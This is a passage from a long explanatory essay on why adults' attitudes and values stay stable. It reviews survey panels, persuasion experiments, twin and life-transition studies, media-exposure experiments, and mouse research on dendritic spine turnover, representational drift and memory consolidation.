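Four years is a short time for detecting lasting change. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up of the test with only three months between interviews, which they note made change less likely (*Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, 2021). Even a low rate of lasting change can add up. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good every two years and nobody did so twice, a fifth would have changed after forty years.

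Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that researchers concluded that lasting change is rare after the formative years because they relied on short panels. He cites growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. His model, which he applied to six long-running panels, allows for both an early imprint and later change.

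Researchers disagree about whether adults' attitudes change at all and about how much. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures what share of the systematic differences in a panel comes from people changing over time rather than differing from the start. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within individuals was common but generally small. In the United States it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree.

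Stockard and colleagues studied values instead of attitudes, surveying 79 Americans, whose average age was about 45 at the start, every year for nine years. Many reported difficult life events, but these had no relation to changes in their values. The researchers take this as support for stability, but their measures of values correlated at only 0.13 to 0.23 over time, far below the figures in larger panels. If most of the variation in answers was noise, life events could hardly have predicted it.

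### Whether openness returns in old age

Visser and Krosnick avoided the problem of unequal experience by presenting people of all ages with the same challenge during telephone interviews. In their first study, 1,511 American adults said whether the United States should send troops to defend an invaded country. The interviewer then asked whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46 per cent said they would. According to their equation, willingness to change was about 15 percentage points lower at 62 than at 18. It was only about one point higher at 75 than at 62, and five or six points higher at 89.

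The second study asked 1,113 people in the San Francisco area about four policies on race and gave them an argument against each answer. Willingness to change fell until around age 50, then recovered more than half of that decline by 75. People who cared more about others' acceptance changed their answers more often, but this did not explain the pattern by age. In the third study, interviewers did not challenge people's answers. They asked 505 Ohio residents for their opinion of global warming either before or after questions about its possible consequences. Thinking about the consequences made people more negative, and the shift was largest among the youngest and the oldest.

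Pooling the three studies produced a clear dip in middle age. But each study compared different people at a single date, so differences between generations could explain part of the pattern, even after adjustment for education, gender and race. The rise in old age also conflicts with Krosnick and Alwin's panel analysis, in which the apparent fall in stability disappeared once they allowed for noisier answers. An older person may yield to an argument in an interview more readily than a middle-aged person and still return to the old view afterwards.

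*Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (Eaton, Visser and colleagues, 2009) offers a social explanation for the resistance to persuasion seen in middle age. Among 912 workers in a national survey, power over other employees rose until about age fifty and then declined. Eaton and colleagues argue that people expect those in charge to be resolute, and that those in charge come to expect it of themselves. In an experiment, people valued resoluteness more after being prompted to think about power. In another national sample, holding powerful roles explained part of the link between age and resistance to persuasion. A fifty-year-old manager may therefore become easier to persuade after she retires, even if her ability to learn hasn't changed.

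### Lowered capacity or little pressure

Adult attitudes could stay the same because adults become less able to change them, perhaps because their brains protect the synapses involved. Or adults could be as changeable as ever but seldom meet anything that would change them. The sociologist Norval Glenn, whom Stockard and colleagues quote, took the second view in 1980. Young adults go through many important events in a short time, and such events are further apart later in life. He wrote that this explanation implies no "decline in the inherent changeability of the individual".

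Repeated interviews alone cannot separate these explanations, because someone who can no longer change and someone whose views nothing has challenged both give a φ of 0.5. The results on gay rights show that adults can still change when the pressure is strong, so a complete loss of capacity cannot explain their stability in general. But a 60-year-old may still need more pressure to change than a 20-year-old.

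Testing whether young adults are more open to change, or just exposed to more pressure to change, requires comparing age groups under the same pressure. *Opening "Openness to Change"* uses Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign, and finds that young adults were more sensitive to it than older adults. Visser and Krosnick's experiments also found that young adults' attitudes were easier to change than those of the middle-aged. These results are evidence against explaining the age difference by exposure alone.

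Young people could be more sensitive to new experiences even if the capacity to learn did not decline with age. Suppose that people judge a party by the average of all their experiences of it, each scored from 0 to 1. If a young voter has had nine experiences scored 0 and then has one scored 1, her judgment rises to 0.1. If an older voter has had 99 experiences scored 0, the same event raises his judgment to only 0.01. Both follow the same rule, but his judgment moves less because he has more past experience. The reasoning behind increasing persistence is similar.

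The challenge experiments also recorded people's answers within a single interview, so they could not show which changes lasted. The three-wave test can detect lasting change, but its respondents faced very different pressures between interviews. Researchers can better separate people's capacity to change from the pressure on them to change by following people whose surroundings changed for years, as the Bennington College study did with students who moved to a politically liberal campus.

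## Twin, life-transition and media studies of self-selected experience

People choose many of the influences on their views. A woman who cares about tradition may marry a man who shares her religion, settle near his parents and read a newspaper friendly to their church. Little in that life would lead her to care less about tradition. If most adults arrange their lives this way, their choices could explain why so few experiences challenge their views later in life.

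### How chosen surroundings act on values

People tend to choose friends, partners, jobs and news sources that suit their dispositions. These then supply examples, arguments and approval that mostly agree with those dispositions. This strengthens them, or at least makes up for the occasional experience that weakens them, so similar dispositions guide the next choices.

A small invented model shows how much this could matter. Give a person a score of 0 on a value if she is at the national average and 1 if she is one standard deviation above it. Each year she moves a tenth of the way towards the average view in her surroundings:

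new score = old score + 0.1 × (average of surroundings − old score)

If her surroundings mirror the nation, their average is 0, so she loses 10 per cent of her score each year, and a score of 1 falls to 0.9¹² = 0.28 after twelve years. If instead four fifths of the people and programmes she meets share her view and the rest mirror the nation, the average of her surroundings is 0.8 times her own score. She is just as open to influence, but she loses only 2 per cent a year and still has a score of 0.98¹² = 0.78 after twelve years.

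This kind of selection preserves whatever view a person currently holds. If a year abroad pushed the woman's score down to 0.5, she would start choosing friends who suited that score and would stay near it. She would return to 1 only if something the year had not changed still guided her choices, such as a marriage, an old circle of friends or an inherited temperament.

In *How People Make Their Own Environments*, Scarr and McCartney (1983) proposed that inherited dispositions guide people's experience, so genes affect development both directly and through the environments people meet. The link between genes and environment is passive when biological parents provide both, as when musical parents pass on a good ear and also fill the house with instruments. It is evocative when other people respond to a child's inherited behaviour, as when a sociable toddler gets more conversation than a shy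 one. It is active when people select their own surroundings, which is called niche picking. Adoption removes the passive link, because adoptive parents provide the home but not the genes.

### Twins before and after leaving home

Young people who leave home start choosing company and routines that their parents used to choose for them. Twins can show whether inherited dispositions guide those choices. The classical twin design, which Hatemi (2010) explains, compares two kinds of pairs whose genetic similarity researchers know. Identical twins develop from a single fertilised egg and have practically the same genes. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds of pairs grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes:

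genetic share = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

shared-environment share = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

If scores for conservatism correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, genes account for 0.4 of the differences between people and a shared upbringing accounts for 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

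Behaviour geneticists who followed twins through childhood and adolescence, and also used a single survey of adult twins, found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood. The influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared among twins in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and was also present in older adults. A German study of twins aged 17 and 23 and their families also found that genetic effects on political leaning grew with age, but its estimates of the shared environment's influence were small at both ages.

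Niche picking would produce this pattern. While twins live at home, the home their parents provide affects both alike. Once they leave, identical twins tend to choose similar lives, while fraternal twins' lives become less alike. The formula counts the results of such choices as genetic. If identical twins inherit a taste for novelty, and both move to a large city and become more liberal by living there, their similar views add to the genetic share even though the city's influence was environmental.

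The same pattern has other possible causes. Genes that influence temperament may have their full effect later in life. Twins who leave home by their early twenties may also differ from those who stay, and the adult twins came from different generations than the children.

The formulas also depend on assumptions that critics dispute. If identical twins have more similar experiences than fraternal twins for reasons unconnected with their own dispositions, the genetic share comes out too high. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used new data to test purely environmental explanations of why twins resemble each other ideologically, and found little support for them. The design also assumes that people choose partners without regard to the trait being studied, which is clearly false for politics. Political scientists who compared thousands of American couples found that spouses resembled each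 other strongly in political attitudes but only weakly in physique and personality, and that part of the political resemblance came from the initial choice of partner rather than from persuasion during the marriage. When parents are alike in a trait, fraternal twins inherit more similar genes for it, so the genetic share comes out too low.

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people at one time is genetic, so it does not show what keeps one person's views the same. Repeated surveys of the same twins are better evidence on that question. Dolan (2024) reports in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* that genes and environment both help to keep ideology stable, while changes come largely from the environment. Inherited dispositions could therefore bring people back towards an earlier position after a passing influence.

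### Values before and after a chosen change

If people choose surroundings that suit their values, which psychologists call self-selection, they should hold those values before they arrive. In socialisation, people take on the values of a setting after they enter it. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, looked for both by giving Schwartz's questionnaires to people who had just begun a new stage of life, and again later.

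| Transition | People followed | Time between first and last survey | Differences at the start | Later change in the relevant values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police training in England | 39 | 9 months | More conformity and power, less self-direction than Britons of the same age range | None detected |
| Psychology or business degree in England | 131 and 65 | Two years | Psychology students higher on benevolence and universalism, lower on power | None on average |
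| Migration from Poland to Britain | 151 | 18 months | More self-direction and stimulation, less power, security, conformity and tradition than Poles at home | Self-direction and power rose |

The police trainees answered the first questionnaire in their second week, before they had worked alongside serving officers. Nine months later, after they had met prisoners and some may have made arrests, their values were no closer to those the job calls for. But with 39 people, the study could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more.

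To check whether the students' differences had arisen in their first weeks at university, Bardi and colleagues surveyed 107 people 8 to 11 months before their courses began. All were fairly or completely sure which of the two subjects they would study. The future business students already rated power 1.29 points higher on a nine-point scale than the future psychology students did, compared with a gap of 1.19 points among students who had started. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more since their first year, but the change in values may have led to the new career plan, or the reverse.

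Migration was the only transition that seemed to alter the group's values. Across all ten values, the gap between the migrants and people in Britain shrank at each survey, which Bardi and colleagues interpret as socialisation. The two values that clearly changed individually, power and self-direction, do not fit that reading well. Britons cared less about power than Poles did, and the migrants arrived caring less about it than either, so when their scores rose they moved closer to both averages. Their self-direction scores were already near the British level on arrival and rose well above it. Moving country may have temporarily reduced the migrants' interest in power, or independence may have become more important to them once they had more of it.

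The migrants' rank order showed no obvious loss of stability within 18 months, despite a new job, home, language and social circle. Correlations between their first and last scores averaged 0.61 across the ten values, compared with 0.53 over one to three years in the Dutch panel, whose members had mostly not changed country. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the questionnaires differed.

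Bardi and colleagues suggest that how much people's values change depends on how many parts of their lives change at once. A police officer who values independence can still pursue it in her spare time, whereas a migrant has fewer parts of life in which to carry on as before. In an earlier study by Bardi and others, people who had been through more life changes also showed more change in their values.

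Self-selection and socialisation can also work in the same direction. Personality researchers have found that experiences mostly deepen the traits that led people to them, which they call the corresponsive principle. Bardi and colleagues cite work by Jackson and others on military service, in which less agreeable young people were more likely to serve and became even less agreeable after joining. Because those who were already low move lower, a panel study would show high rank-order stability while individuals moved further apart. Some settings also change people who were alike when they entered. In one study, engineering students began with the same attitudes as arts and social science students but became more favourable to harsh punishment of criminals over their courses.

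### The Bennington studies

The best-known example of people's chosen company preserving a change in their attitudes comes from Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont. In 1935 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began measuring the political attitudes of its students, most of whom came from wealthy, conservative families. He tested each class on entry and again before graduation. The college was politically liberal, and many students became more liberal while they were there.

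Newcomb went back to the graduates in the 1960s and found that their college views had largely lasted. Many had married men and made friends who shared those views, and he credited these husbands and friends with sustaining the views. A record on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a third round of interviews, by telephone, with about 400 of the women to trace their attitudes over some fifty years.

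This is what the invented model predicts. The college changed the women's views, and their later choices followed the new views rather than those they grew up with. But the women chose their husbands, and one with firm liberal convictions would probably marry a liberal and might have stayed liberal whomever she married. Husbands and wives would have similar attitudes whether or not marriage sustained the women's views, so agreement alone cannot show that it did.

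A study of volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, deals with part of this problem by comparing those who went with those who dropped out beforehand. Those who went had lower incomes later in life, partly because they looked for work in activism, and they divorced more often. Both groups had volunteered, so their earlier sympathies cannot easily explain the whole difference. But the reasons the others dropped out, perhaps anxious parents or their own doubts, may explain some of it.

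### Choosing agreeable information

News is easier to study than marriage because researchers can offer it in controlled amounts. In a typical experiment on selective exposure, people state an opinion and then choose articles from a list, half of which support it. In an early experiment from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or upbringing mattered more for a child's development, and a large majority chose to hear a speech on their own side.

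Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled studies of how people choose between agreeable and opposing information. They found a preference for agreeable information of 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). By the usual conversion, that is odds of about 1.9 to 1, or roughly 66 agreeable choices in every hundred. The analysis covered 91 studies with about 8,000 participants, according to LeCompte's *Overview of Confirmation Bias*. The preference was stronger when the issue touched people's values, when they held their opinion with conviction, or when that opinion had just been challenged. It reversed when the opposing information was useful, as it is for someone preparing for a debate.

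A person who picks opposing views a third of the time still has regular contact with them, but people's surroundings narrow the options before they choose. Hart and colleagues describe a 1965 review in which selective exposure appeared strong in natural settings, where agreeable information is more plentiful, and inconsistent in laboratory experiments, where participants chose from a balanced list.

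There is less evidence that avoiding disagreement affects later views. In *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time*, participants in Spain gave their opinion on increasing support for refugees, then chose between two lotteries. One offered a chance to win 10 euros but required reading arguments against their opinion, while the other offered a chance to win 7 euros and required reading arguments for it. Avoiding the opposing arguments predicted later views on diversity, but something else may have caused both. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that people dislike the other party's news outlets partly because they rarely see them and rely on inaccurate stereotypes. Contact with the outlets can therefore improve people's opinion of them.

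### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid people for a month to watch news they would not normally choose. According to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine, they recruited about 800 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News who rarely watched its more liberal rival CNN. The viewers reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 per cent called themselves Republicans. Broockman and Kalla offered more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and used regular quizzes to check that they did. From the end of August to late September the paid viewers averaged almost six hours of CNN a week.

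CNN gave much more time than Fox to COVID-19 and the integrity of the coming election, according to an interview with Broockman and Kalla in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, published by the governance research network EGAP. The paid viewers learned things that Fox had covered less, and their opinion of President Trump shifted. Their attitudes also became more moderate, according to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 paper.

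The experiment replaced only part of the viewers' surroundings. They kept their families and friends, and, as Truth or Fiction points out, Broockman and Kalla never told them to stop watching Fox. The first survey went out three days after the payments ended, so viewers had little time to return to their old habits. Whether any shift lasts depends on what people watch after the payments stop. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

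Other experimenters asked participants whether they would rather watch partisan news or entertainment, and then assigned programmes to them. A single viewing of partisan news moved the attitudes of people who preferred entertainment by almost half the existing gap between the two sides' news audiences, but it moved people who preferred partisan news less. When researchers judged preferences by what people actually consumed instead of what they said they liked, those with the most one-sided habits hardly changed their views on policy, and the few changes came mostly from sources on their own side. Choosing their own news cannot fully explain why these people's views are stable, because their views held firm even when someone else chose for them.

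### Changing what Facebook users saw

A much larger experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources without asking users to do anything. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to change the feeds of a random half of 23,377 American users for three months around the 2020 election. In these feeds, Facebook gave a lower ranking to posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The share of such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. Posts from politically opposed sources rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and posts from sources that leaned neither way made up most of the difference.

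The users' attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight outcomes, including ideological extremity and hostility to the other party, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 of a standard deviation on each. Users also resisted the change slightly by clicking on, liking or sharing a higher proportion of the agreeable posts they still saw. All the attitude surveys took place while the altered feeds were running, so the experiment could not show what would happen once the feeds returned to normal.

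The null result is weak evidence against the idea that selection stabilises values over decades. If agreeable sources score 1, opposed sources −1 and the rest 0, the normal feed averages 0.537 − 0.207 = 0.33 and the altered feed 0.362 − 0.279 = 0.08. In the invented model, a user who moves a tenth of the way towards her surroundings each year moves a fortieth of the way in three months. Even if Facebook were her only source of information, the altered feed would leave her score 0.25 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.006 lower than the normal one, far too little for the experiment to detect. If the feeds differed for decades, the gap in her score could become large.

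Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot measure the cumulative effect of years of social media use. They also note that only about 7 per cent of what a typical user sees is political, and that most people get a small part of their information from social media.

### Surroundings that people do not choose

The clearest test of how self-selection affects values would be to remove people's choice of experiences for years. No experiment does this to adults, but some people have lived in similar conditions, and a language model has little choice over what it learns from because its developers pick its training data. Schwartz and Bardi found that citizens of former communist countries held values suited to life under communism, which most of them had not chosen. Long exposure to an imposed system may therefore shape values. However, countries also differed before communism,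 so the comparison cannot show how much the system changed people's values.

Students usually have less say over their roommates than over their friends, so roommates are a milder case of self-selected experience. PsyPost reports that Logan Strother and colleagues found that college roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology. Studies of adult work are harder to interpret. People in jobs that allow autonomy tend to value self-direction, and people in closely supervised jobs tend to value conformity, but the classic surveys questioned workers only once, so they cannot show whether the job or the value came first.

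Scarr argued, more radically, that most differences between environments within the normal range are "functionally equivalent" for a child's development, a claim her critics rejected. If she was right, niche picking would do little to stabilise anyone's values, because one ordinary environment would affect a person much like another. The Bennington students and the roommates suggest that ordinary environments do differ in their effects, at least on attitudes and in early adulthood.

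Selection may matter most for older adults. Some political scientists have proposed that party loyalty hardens with age only because older people seldom move house or make new friends, and Glenn proposed a similar explanation for attitudes in general.

The invented model shows why panel surveys cannot separate openness from selection. If random events kept the spread of scores in the population constant, the corrected twelve-year correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 would mean that people lose 2 to 4 per cent of their distance from the average each year. This could happen if people moved 3 per cent of the way towards average surroundings each year, or if they moved 15 per cent a year but four fifths of their surroundings agreed with them. The two groups would differ sharply only in surroundings they had not chosen. After one year in completely average surroundings, a score of 1 would fall to 0.97 in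 the first group and to 0.85 in the second.

The human evidence leans towards selection of experience being only part of the reason values stay stable. The paid Fox viewers moderated their attitudes within a month. But the migrants kept most of their rank order after their surroundings changed, and viewers with the most one-sided habits hardly changed their views on policy, so stability over a year or two probably does not depend on selection alone. Judging by the Bennington study, selection could contribute a lot over decades, but no one has measured its effect while holding friends, work and news fixed. Experimenters can come closer with laboratory animals, because they control almost everything the animals encounter and can also see which synapses survive.

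## Animal experiments on synapse turnover, consolidation and replay

Laboratory mice have almost no choice of surroundings, so niche picking can explain little of the stability in their behaviour. Experiments on these animals concern skills, places and fears, which are much simpler than human values, but they show how much a brain can change while behaviour stays the same.

### How researchers watch spines

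Most excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, sit on dendritic spines, so researchers count spines as a stand-in for synapses. They use mice in which a small share of neurons produce a fluorescent protein, and scan the living brain with a two-photon microscope, whose infrared laser reaches deeper into tissue than visible light does. *An experimental protocol for in vivo imaging of neuronal structural plasticity* (Stetter, Hirschberg and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways of making a window in the skull, either replacing a piece of bone with glass or grinding the bone until it is thin enough to see through. The mice recovered for 14 days and then lay under anaesthesia for sessions of 45 to 60 minutes.

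Opening the skull disturbs the brain more than thinning it, but thinned bone has to be thinned again before later sessions, and each time it gets harder to avoid damaging the cortex. *Ketamine and selective activation of parvalbumin interneurons inhibit stress-induced dendritic spine elimination*, which used bone thinned to about 20 micrometres, therefore limited imaging to three sessions per animal.

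The microscope also reaches only part of each cell. According to *Nogo Receptor 1 Limits Tactile Task Performance Independent of Basal Anatomical Plasticity*, studies of the cortex mostly cover the outermost branches of a small percentage of neurons whose cell bodies lie deeper. The researchers found normal spine turnover in mutant mice and could not explain why another laboratory had reported much higher turnover in the same strains.

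### Turnover in cortex and hippocampus

Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that early estimates of spine turnover in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, ranged from 4 per cent a month to 40 per cent in eight days. If these were steady rates of loss, 61 per cent of spines would survive a year at the slower rate and almost none at the faster. The type of imaging window may explain part of the difference, since studies that image through thinned skull tend to find more stable spines.

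But spines do not disappear at a steady rate. Many vanish within days, while others stay for as long as anyone has watched. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, reanalysed earlier data from the neocortex and found that the best description had 50 to 60 per cent permanent spines and an average lifetime of about five days for the rest. Under such a model,

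share surviving = permanent share + (1 − permanent share) × e^(−days ÷ lifetime of the others)

If 55 per cent of spines are permanent, 36 per cent of the original spines disappear in eight days but only 45 per cent in a year. Extrapolating from the first week would therefore greatly overestimate the long-term loss.

Attardo and colleagues measured synapse turnover in CA1, part of the hippocampus, a deep brain structure needed for remembering places and events. They lowered a thin lens through a glass tube to just above CA1 and photographed the same dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, every three days for three weeks. In four mice, 46 per cent of spines appeared in every session.

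That figure was misleading because CA1 spines are so crowded that neighbours can blur into one. In tissue slices viewed with a much sharper microscope, 23 per cent of what had looked like single spines were two spines and 6 per cent were three. A blurred pair appears to survive as long as either spine does. If each has a 20 per cent chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent. After correcting for this, Attardo and colleagues found that the best model had no permanent spines and a mean lifetime of about ten days, which they report as one to two weeks.

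| Days after the first image | CA1: no permanent spines, 10-day lifetime | Neocortex: 55% permanent, 5-day lifetime for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45% survive | 64% survive |
| 30 | 5% | 55% |
| 90 | Almost none | 55% |

Models with some permanent CA1 spines fitted the data less well, but the data could not rule out all such models. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* reports rapid turnover in living animals, measured with a microscope sharp enough to reduce blurring.

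The two regions also responded differently to a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, the molecules that detect when both sides of a synapse are active together. The drug stabilises spines in the neocortex, but in CA1 it briefly made spines disappear about twice as fast as they formed, and spine density fell by 12 per cent. Moving the mice to a richer environment had no measurable effect on turnover in CA1.

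Attardo and colleagues see a match between the lifetime of hippocampal spines and the three to four weeks for which a mouse's memories depend on the hippocampus. They suggest that the hippocampus can tolerate losing its connections because it holds memories only temporarily, while the neocortex keeps the longer-lasting ones. If they are right, the figures for the neocortex matter more for anything that resembles a value.

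### Which spines survive

Researchers studying CA1 have often anaesthetised the same mice repeatedly, which can alter how long spines last. Rais and Wiegert (2026) avoided this in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* by imaging awake mice on a treadmill. They used light to stimulate neurons that send signals to CA1 and looked for a rise in calcium inside each spine, a sign that its synapse had passed the signal on. They followed 929 spines on 17 dendrites in five mice, imaging them every four days for 16 days.

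The 175 spines that responded at least once were larger on average than the others and survived longer. Larger spines generally carry stronger synapses, so stronger synapses seem to survive longer. The experiment does not show that strength causes survival, because Rais and Wiegert did not strengthen any synapses. Some unresponsive spines may also have carried strong synapses from neurons that the light did not stimulate.

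Only 18 per cent of the responsive spines responded in more than one session, but the share of spines responding on each dendrite stayed stable, as did the size of the dendrite's overall response. A neuron can therefore receive a steady amount of input even though the synapses that deliver it keep changing.

Learning helps some new dendritic spines last longer. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* reports that when mice learned to reach through a narrow gap for a food pellet, new spines soon formed in the part of the motor cortex that controls the paw. About half were still there eight days later, more than usual for new spines, and mice that kept more of them performed better. Further training also sped up the loss of older spines, so the total density returned to its earlier level.

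### Representational drift

When connections change this much, the activity of individual neurons might change too. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, tested this in five mice that had already mastered a virtual T-shaped maze. White or black walls at the start showed which way to turn for a reward. The walls then looked the same on every trial, so the mouse had to remember the cue until the junction. For about a month, the researchers recorded the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which links what an animal senses to what it does. The task depends on this region, since silencing it in other trained mice reduced the share of correct turns from about 85 per cent to just above chance.

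On any one day, about 29 per cent of the active neurons carried information about the type of trial. Over weeks, that group changed almost as much as if it had been reshuffled at random. Only about 2 per cent of neurons carried the information on every day the team could identify them. That is still more than chance would produce, because if 29 per cent were drawn at random each day, practically no neuron would be informative on fifteen days out of fifteen. A small minority therefore seems to have kept its role.

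The mice meanwhile performed about as well as before. The proportion of neurons active at some point in the maze did not change, and neither did the overall distribution of information among them. A fixed rule for reading the trial type from the whole population stayed better than chance for over a week. This may be because individual neurons often lost or gained a preference for one type of trial, but only about 5 per cent switched from one type to the other. A neuron that the rule took as evidence for "left" would therefore more often stop indicating either type than come to indicate "right".

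Driscoll and colleagues also taught the mice new associations. The neurons already involved in the old task developed new activity patterns for the new one, and the old patterns drifted at about the same rate as before. The researchers suggest that drift balances learning with memory. Their results are compatible with that idea, but they did not test whether stopping the drift impairs learning.

Drift differs between brain regions. *The brain in motion*, a review by Mau, Hasselmo and Cai (2020), describes drift in the hippocampus, parietal cortex and areas that control movement, though the evidence for movement areas conflicts. Driscoll and colleagues cite mostly stable responses in sensory areas. Even in CA1, part of the hippocampus, 15 to 25 per cent of neurons fire in the same places for weeks, which is enough to work out accurately where the animal is. Mau and colleagues propose that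 stable cells and spines could hold the main features of a memory while the rest change.

Synapse turnover is an obvious candidate for the cause of drift, but Mau and colleagues note that nobody had shown this directly, which would require imaging the spines and activity of the same cells over a long period. Turnover may not need neural activity, since synapses in cultured neurons keep forming and disappearing after researchers block all firing. It may also help learning, since in one experiment, mice whose spines turned over faster before training learned better.

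The mice in the maze practised almost every day and received rewards for correct turns. Their brains may have used this feedback to correct errors as they arose, much as alternating examples kept the shop program candid. The experiment cannot show whether a skill left unused for a year would drift beyond repair.

### Consolidation through new proteins

The most studied form of lasting change in synapses is long-term potentiation, in which a burst of activity strengthens a connection. According to Abraham and colleagues, how long the strengthening lasts depends on the cell's ability to make proteins. Without new proteins, it lasts a few hours at most. If the cell makes proteins from genetic instructions already present near the synapse, it can last for days, and if the cell also copies new instructions from its genes, it can last for weeks or longer. In one experiment it lasted at least a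 year.

Researchers can therefore test consolidation with drugs that block protein synthesis. Mice given such a drug after learning to fear a place later behave as if they had forgotten it. *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex* reports that, in monkeys that had learned sequences of movements, blocking protein synthesis in the motor cortex disturbed performance from memory less after long training than earlier on. This is one of the closer animal parallels to the finding that adults' priorities become firmer with age, although the difference in the monkeys came from the amount of practice and hardly from their age.

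Consolidated memories still need maintenance, unlike the frozen weights of a network. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that, even months after learning, keeping a memory intact requires synaptic changes that depend on NMDA receptors.

### How earlier activity affects later change

Metaplasticity, a change in how easily a synapse can be strengthened or weakened, is harder to observe than strengthening because it can occur without immediately changing how strongly the synapse transmits. In one influential model, a neuron's recent activity sets the threshold above which further activity strengthens a synapse instead of weakening it. The threshold rises after a period of high activity, which prevents runaway strengthening. Because the model concerns recent activity, it does not by itself explain why something learned thirty years ago resists change.

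Experiments show that activity at one synapse can affect how long a change at another lasts. Researchers grew a sensory neuron of the sea slug *Aplysia* in a dish so that it connected to two motor neurons. Five pulses of the chemical messenger serotonin at one connection strengthened it for a long time without changing the other. A single pulse normally strengthens a connection only briefly, but when one connection received five pulses and the other received one, both stayed stronger for a long time. Abraham and colleagues' explanation is that the single pulse leaves a "tag" at the synapse, and the tag captures proteins that the cell makes in response to the five pulses. In mammals, this process can link events hours apart. This suggests that the brain may remember an ordinary experience for longer if it happens close in time to an important one.

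Earlier learning can also change how later learning works, sometimes by making the brain more flexible. Animals that had never done a water-maze task learned it poorly when a drug blocked their NMDA receptors, but *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (Trettenbrein, 2016) reports that animals that had already learned one maze could learn a second almost normally under the same drug. Neither this experiment nor the sea-slug work tests whether synapses become harder to change after years of use, as they would have to if metaplasticity explains adult stability.

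### Replay in the hippocampus

Place cells in the hippocampus each fire when an animal is at a particular spot, so a rat running along a track activates a sequence of them. Electrode recordings show that the same cells tend to fire again in the same order while the rat rests or sleeps, but within a fraction of a second. Many of these sequences occur during short, sharp bursts of hippocampal activity. After each day's training, experimenters have tested whether the bursts matter for learning by detecting them as they began and cutting them short with a small electrical pulse. Rats whose bursts were interrupted were worse at learning where to find food in a maze than rats that received the same pulses at other moments.

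This is evidence that activity in the bursts helps to make a memory last, but a pulse interrupts all the activity in a burst, not only the replayed sequence. The evidence also concerns memories in their first days. Mau and colleagues cite simulations in which repeated reactivation preserves strengthened synapses, so replay could also maintain older memories. To explain why a person's values stay stable, replay would have to maintain them for decades, and selectively enough to preserve a concern for honesty while letting the memory of where the person parked last week fade.

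### Erasing a skill by shrinking spines

Hayashi-Takagi, Kasai and colleagues (2015) tested directly whether particular synapses hold a skill. They designed a protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. Mice learned to balance on a rotating rod while the protein marked spines in their motor cortex. According to *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, the mice lost the skill when the researchers then shone light on this region, but performed as well as before on a different task they had learned earlier. General damage to the motor cortex would probably have impaired performance on both tasks.

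The marked spines lay in only 10 to 20 per cent of neurons, with about a hundred in each, according to UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that more than half of the spines strengthened by a second task, walking along a beam, were ones the rod task had not strengthened, while retraining on the rod strengthened the same spines as the original rod training.

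Timing limits what the experiment can show about lasting memory. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the light disrupted the skill immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. One possibility is that the skill no longer depended on those spines by then. But Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues think that by the second day the protein marked spines that had grown spontaneously instead of those that training had strengthened. If so, the light missed the strengthened spines, and the result doesn't show where the skill was stored.

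### Whether synapses hold lasting memories

Trettenbrein argues that neuroscientists have been wrong to look for lasting memory in synapses. Synapses turn over even when an animal is learning nothing, and he calculates that the connections formed while learning a skill will eventually vanish, although the skill can last for life. He argues that either the brain keeps rewriting its memories into new synapses, or memory depends less on synapses than most researchers think. He favors the second explanation and suggests that neurons may store memories inside the cell, perhaps in molecules such as DNA or RNA, which are suited to holding information.

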